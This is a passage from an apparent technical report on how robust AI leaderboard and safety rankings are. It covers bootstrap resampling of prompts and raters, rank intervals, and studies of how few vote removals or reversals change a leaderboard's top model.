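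In the safety judgements from earlier sections, all four rules in *KSAFE-MM* ranked the same model safest, but the mean and the failure rate of the MOOVE clinicians' harmlessness scores ranked different models safest. On preference data, PRISM's ranking changed mostly in the middle, and MedArena's methods differed most in where they ranked a model with very few votes.

### Resampling whole prompts and raters

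To resample, a computer draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. It keeps all the judgements for each prompt together, refits the ranking and records each model's place. After 1,000 rounds, the evaluator can see how often each model came first.

If raters differ too, the computer draws raters separately from prompts in each round. To find how many times a judgement counts, it multiplies the number of times the prompt was drawn by the number of times the rater was drawn. If the prompt was drawn twice and the rater three times, the judgement counts six times.

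The choice of which units to resample can matter more than the choice of aggregation method. The 5,180 main questions in *DiagnosticIQ* came from only 118 fault-detection rules, or about 44 questions per rule. A model that understood a rule tended to answer many of its questions correctly. When De Silva and colleagues treated rules instead of questions as the independent units, the confidence intervals became 3.2 times as wide. Intervals that wide correspond to roughly 500 independent questions, and another calculation in the paper gives as few as 130.

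The wider intervals removed the evidence for a clear leader. Resampling questions had given Opus a Bradley–Terry lead of about 30 points over Gemini, with intervals that barely overlapped. When the analysis was done by rule, a test of the difference in accuracy between the top two models gave a p-value of 0.51, so chance could easily explain the difference. Safety tests often have the same structure, with many prompts written from one template or one type of attack. When they do, an evaluator should resample the templates or attack types.

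Fitting every method on the list to each resample also helps. If two methods almost always rank the same model first within a resample, but that model changes from one resample to the next, the evaluator needs more prompts. If the methods disagree within nearly every resample, more prompts of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator has to decide which method suits the question better.

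The number of prompts needed for a stable ranking depends on which positions matter. In *DashArena*, rankings from random sets of 25 tasks had an average τ of 0.81 with the full ranking, rising to 0.87 with 50 tasks and 0.95 with 100. Every 100-task sample had the same model in first place. But each of those samples contained five sixths of the tasks, so they were bound to resemble the full set.

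### Rank intervals

Beside the rank spread, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold, Arena now publishes a raw rank, the model's place in order of score with no ties. In this invented example, higher scores are better:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1050 | 1040 to 1060 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1035 | 1025 to 1045 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1020 | 1010 to 1030 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

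No other model's interval lies entirely above A's, so A's best place is first. Only B's interval reaches above the bottom of A's, so A's worst place is second. B's interval overlaps both of the others, so B could hold any place. C can't be first, because A's whole interval is above C's.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule A and C are tied, because either could be second. But they can't both be second, and their confidence intervals don't overlap, so the data clearly favour A over C.

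Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. A leads B by 15 points, and each score has a standard error of about 5.1. If the errors are independent, the lead has a standard error of about 7.2, which makes the lead just large enough to be statistically significant. The interval for the difference between A and B is a better basis for choosing between them than their separate intervals.

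Resampling gives a rank interval more directly. The evaluator lists a model's rank in each of 1,000 resamples and drops the 25 lowest and 25 highest, and the remaining ranks give the interval. This accounts for models' scores rising and falling together, for example because the same prompts are hard for all of them.

### The fewest votes that change the leader

The last check looks for judgements that the result depends on. Trying every combination would take too long. A file of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes, and each would need a new fit. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, narrow the search with an approximation:

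1. Fit Bradley–Terry to all the votes.
2. Pair the leader with each rival, starting with the closest.
3. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between the two.
4. Choose the votes whose removal would reduce the leader's advantage most, up to a set number.
5. Remove them, refit the model exactly and check whether the rival now leads. If it doesn't, try the next rival.

Repeating the test with different limits on removals shows how few are enough to change the leader. To check a top five instead of a single leader, the method pairs each model in the group with each model outside it.

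The estimate in step 3 uses calculus instead of a new fit. For a vote between models a and b, removal changes the strengths by about:

−(y − p) H⁻¹x

Here y is 1 if model a won and 0 if it lost, and p is the fitted chance that model a would win. The vector x has 1 for model a, −1 for model b and 0 for every other model. The matrix H describes how much information all the votes together provide about the strengths.

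Surprising results therefore have the most influence. If a model loses when it had a 95% chance of winning, y − p is −0.95, while if it loses to an equally strong model, y − p is −0.5. Removing the surprising loss helps the model nearly twice as much, other things being equal.

In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to change the top-ranked model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In both removed votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

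The top ranking was harder to change on MT-bench, where mostly graduate-level annotators compared six models on 80 questions. Moving Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4 took 92 of the 3,355 votes.

Huang and colleagues also applied the check to ranks that allow for uncertainty, in which models with overlapping intervals can share first place. In the Chatbot Arena file, removing 29 votes added another model to those sharing first place.

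### What worst-case removal proves

The researchers confirmed the result for those two votes by removing them and refitting the model, which proves that the order of two models depended on a very small margin. But if the search finds no small set of votes that changes the ranking, one may still exist, because the approximation can miss it.

The result doesn't prove that the two votes were mistakes or that new data would change the leader. Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader than removing votes chosen for that purpose. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset they tried, including MT-bench, the leader stayed first in all 100.

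A small percentage can also mislead when datasets differ in size. Suppose all N votes are between two closely matched models. A lead of two standard errors is about 2√N more wins than losses, so removing 2√N of the leader's wins erases it. That is 3.5% of 3,355 votes but 0.8% of 57,477. Under the 1% threshold that Huang and colleagues use, a lead with the same statistical strength would count as robust in the smaller dataset but not in the larger one.

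Their results fit this pattern. Only three of their nine datasets needed more than 1% of comparisons removed, and those were the three smallest. The researchers suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also had fewer votes, and close rivals were less likely among its six models than among the 64 in the Chatbot Arena file.

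The Chatbot Arena file is also historical, so the finding is not direct evidence about Arena's current leader. The file's top two models date from November 2023 and January 2024. They were successive previews from the same developer, so a near-tie between them is unsurprising.

An evaluator can do the check by hand for failure rates. On Scale AI's retired leaderboard, the top two models had 8 and 10 high-harm answers in 1,000. Removing three of the second model's high-harm answers would put it first.

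In a safety ranking, specialists should review the most influential judgements before anyone discards them. A strong model's unexpected loss may come from a rater's careless click, but it may also come from the one conversation in which the model gave lethal advice.

### Adding and reversing votes, and removing models

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the same approach to other changes. It estimates how dropping, adding or reversing a vote, or removing a whole model, affects the top ranks, Kendall's tau and the width of the confidence intervals.

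These are the smallest numbers of changes that each study found to be enough to replace the leader:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
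| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

The two studies report different numbers of removals for three of these datasets. Both used approximate searches, so each figure shows that a set of that size exists but not that it is the smallest. If the underlying fits were the same, the smaller figure is closer to the true minimum, and the search that found a set of 179 removals on WebDev Arena missed a much smaller one.

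Reversing two models' order by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply reversing it, but the number could still be small. On the Chatbot Arena file, removing 2 votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place. Removing 19 put the 23rd-place model's whole confidence interval above that of the 22nd. Someone who can choose which 19 votes to discard can make a near-tie look like a statistically significant difference, which is a good reason to set the rules for excluding votes before counting them.

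Reversing the 30 most influential Chatbot Arena votes hardly changed the overall order. It lowered τ only to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Removing the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the comparisons, had a larger effect, moving 28 other models, one of them by ten places.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also combine three aspects of robustness into one score from 0 to 1. The human votes from Chatbot Arena score 0.001 for the security of first place, 0.976 for the stability of the confidence intervals and 0.993 for the overall order. The combined score, which matches their mean, is 0.656, almost the same as MT-bench's 0.662. The first-place score is the relevant one for identifying the safest model, and averaging hides how low it is.

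The framework can also help decide which comparisons to collect next. Adding 12 well-chosen comparisons narrowed a model's confidence interval by 0.17% to 0.72%, depending on the dataset, while adding 12 random ones narrowed it by at most 0.08%. But even 12 well-chosen comparisons won't resolve a near-tie in a dataset of thousands.

### What a published ranking should disclose

Outsiders can repeat all five checks if the publisher releases the individual judgements, with codes to show which ones share a prompt or a rater. Codes also let the publisher keep dangerous prompts private and protect the raters' identities. Alongside the data, a safety ranking should state:

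- the question it answers, what counts as a failure and any weights for severity
- the exact version of each model, the dates of testing, and any models or results left out
- the number of prompts, answers and raters for each model, with raw counts such as "0 failures in 20"
- who judged the answers, how often judges agreed, and the version and instructions of any AI judge
- the aggregation method and its settings, including the treatment of ties, the prior strength, the group used for shrinkage and the weight of each test
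- confidence and rank intervals, and whether they come from resampling answers, prompts, templates or raters
- the order under every method on the evaluator's original list, including any that changed the leader
- the smallest set of judgements found whose removal changes first place, and what specialists concluded about them

A report on X, Y and Z could state the main result in two sentences: "Y ranks first if the prior strength is above about 5 answers, and X ranks first if it is lower. X has given only 20 answers, so we are testing it further."

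If the leader changes between defensible methods, or if the interval for its lead includes zero, the publisher should list the models as joint first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest treating low robustness as a reason to collect more data or delay an update, not as proof that the data are invalid. Huang and colleagues recommend asking raters how confident they are and removing prompts that don't help distinguish the models. A safety evaluator who removes such prompts should still keep the ones on which every model fails.
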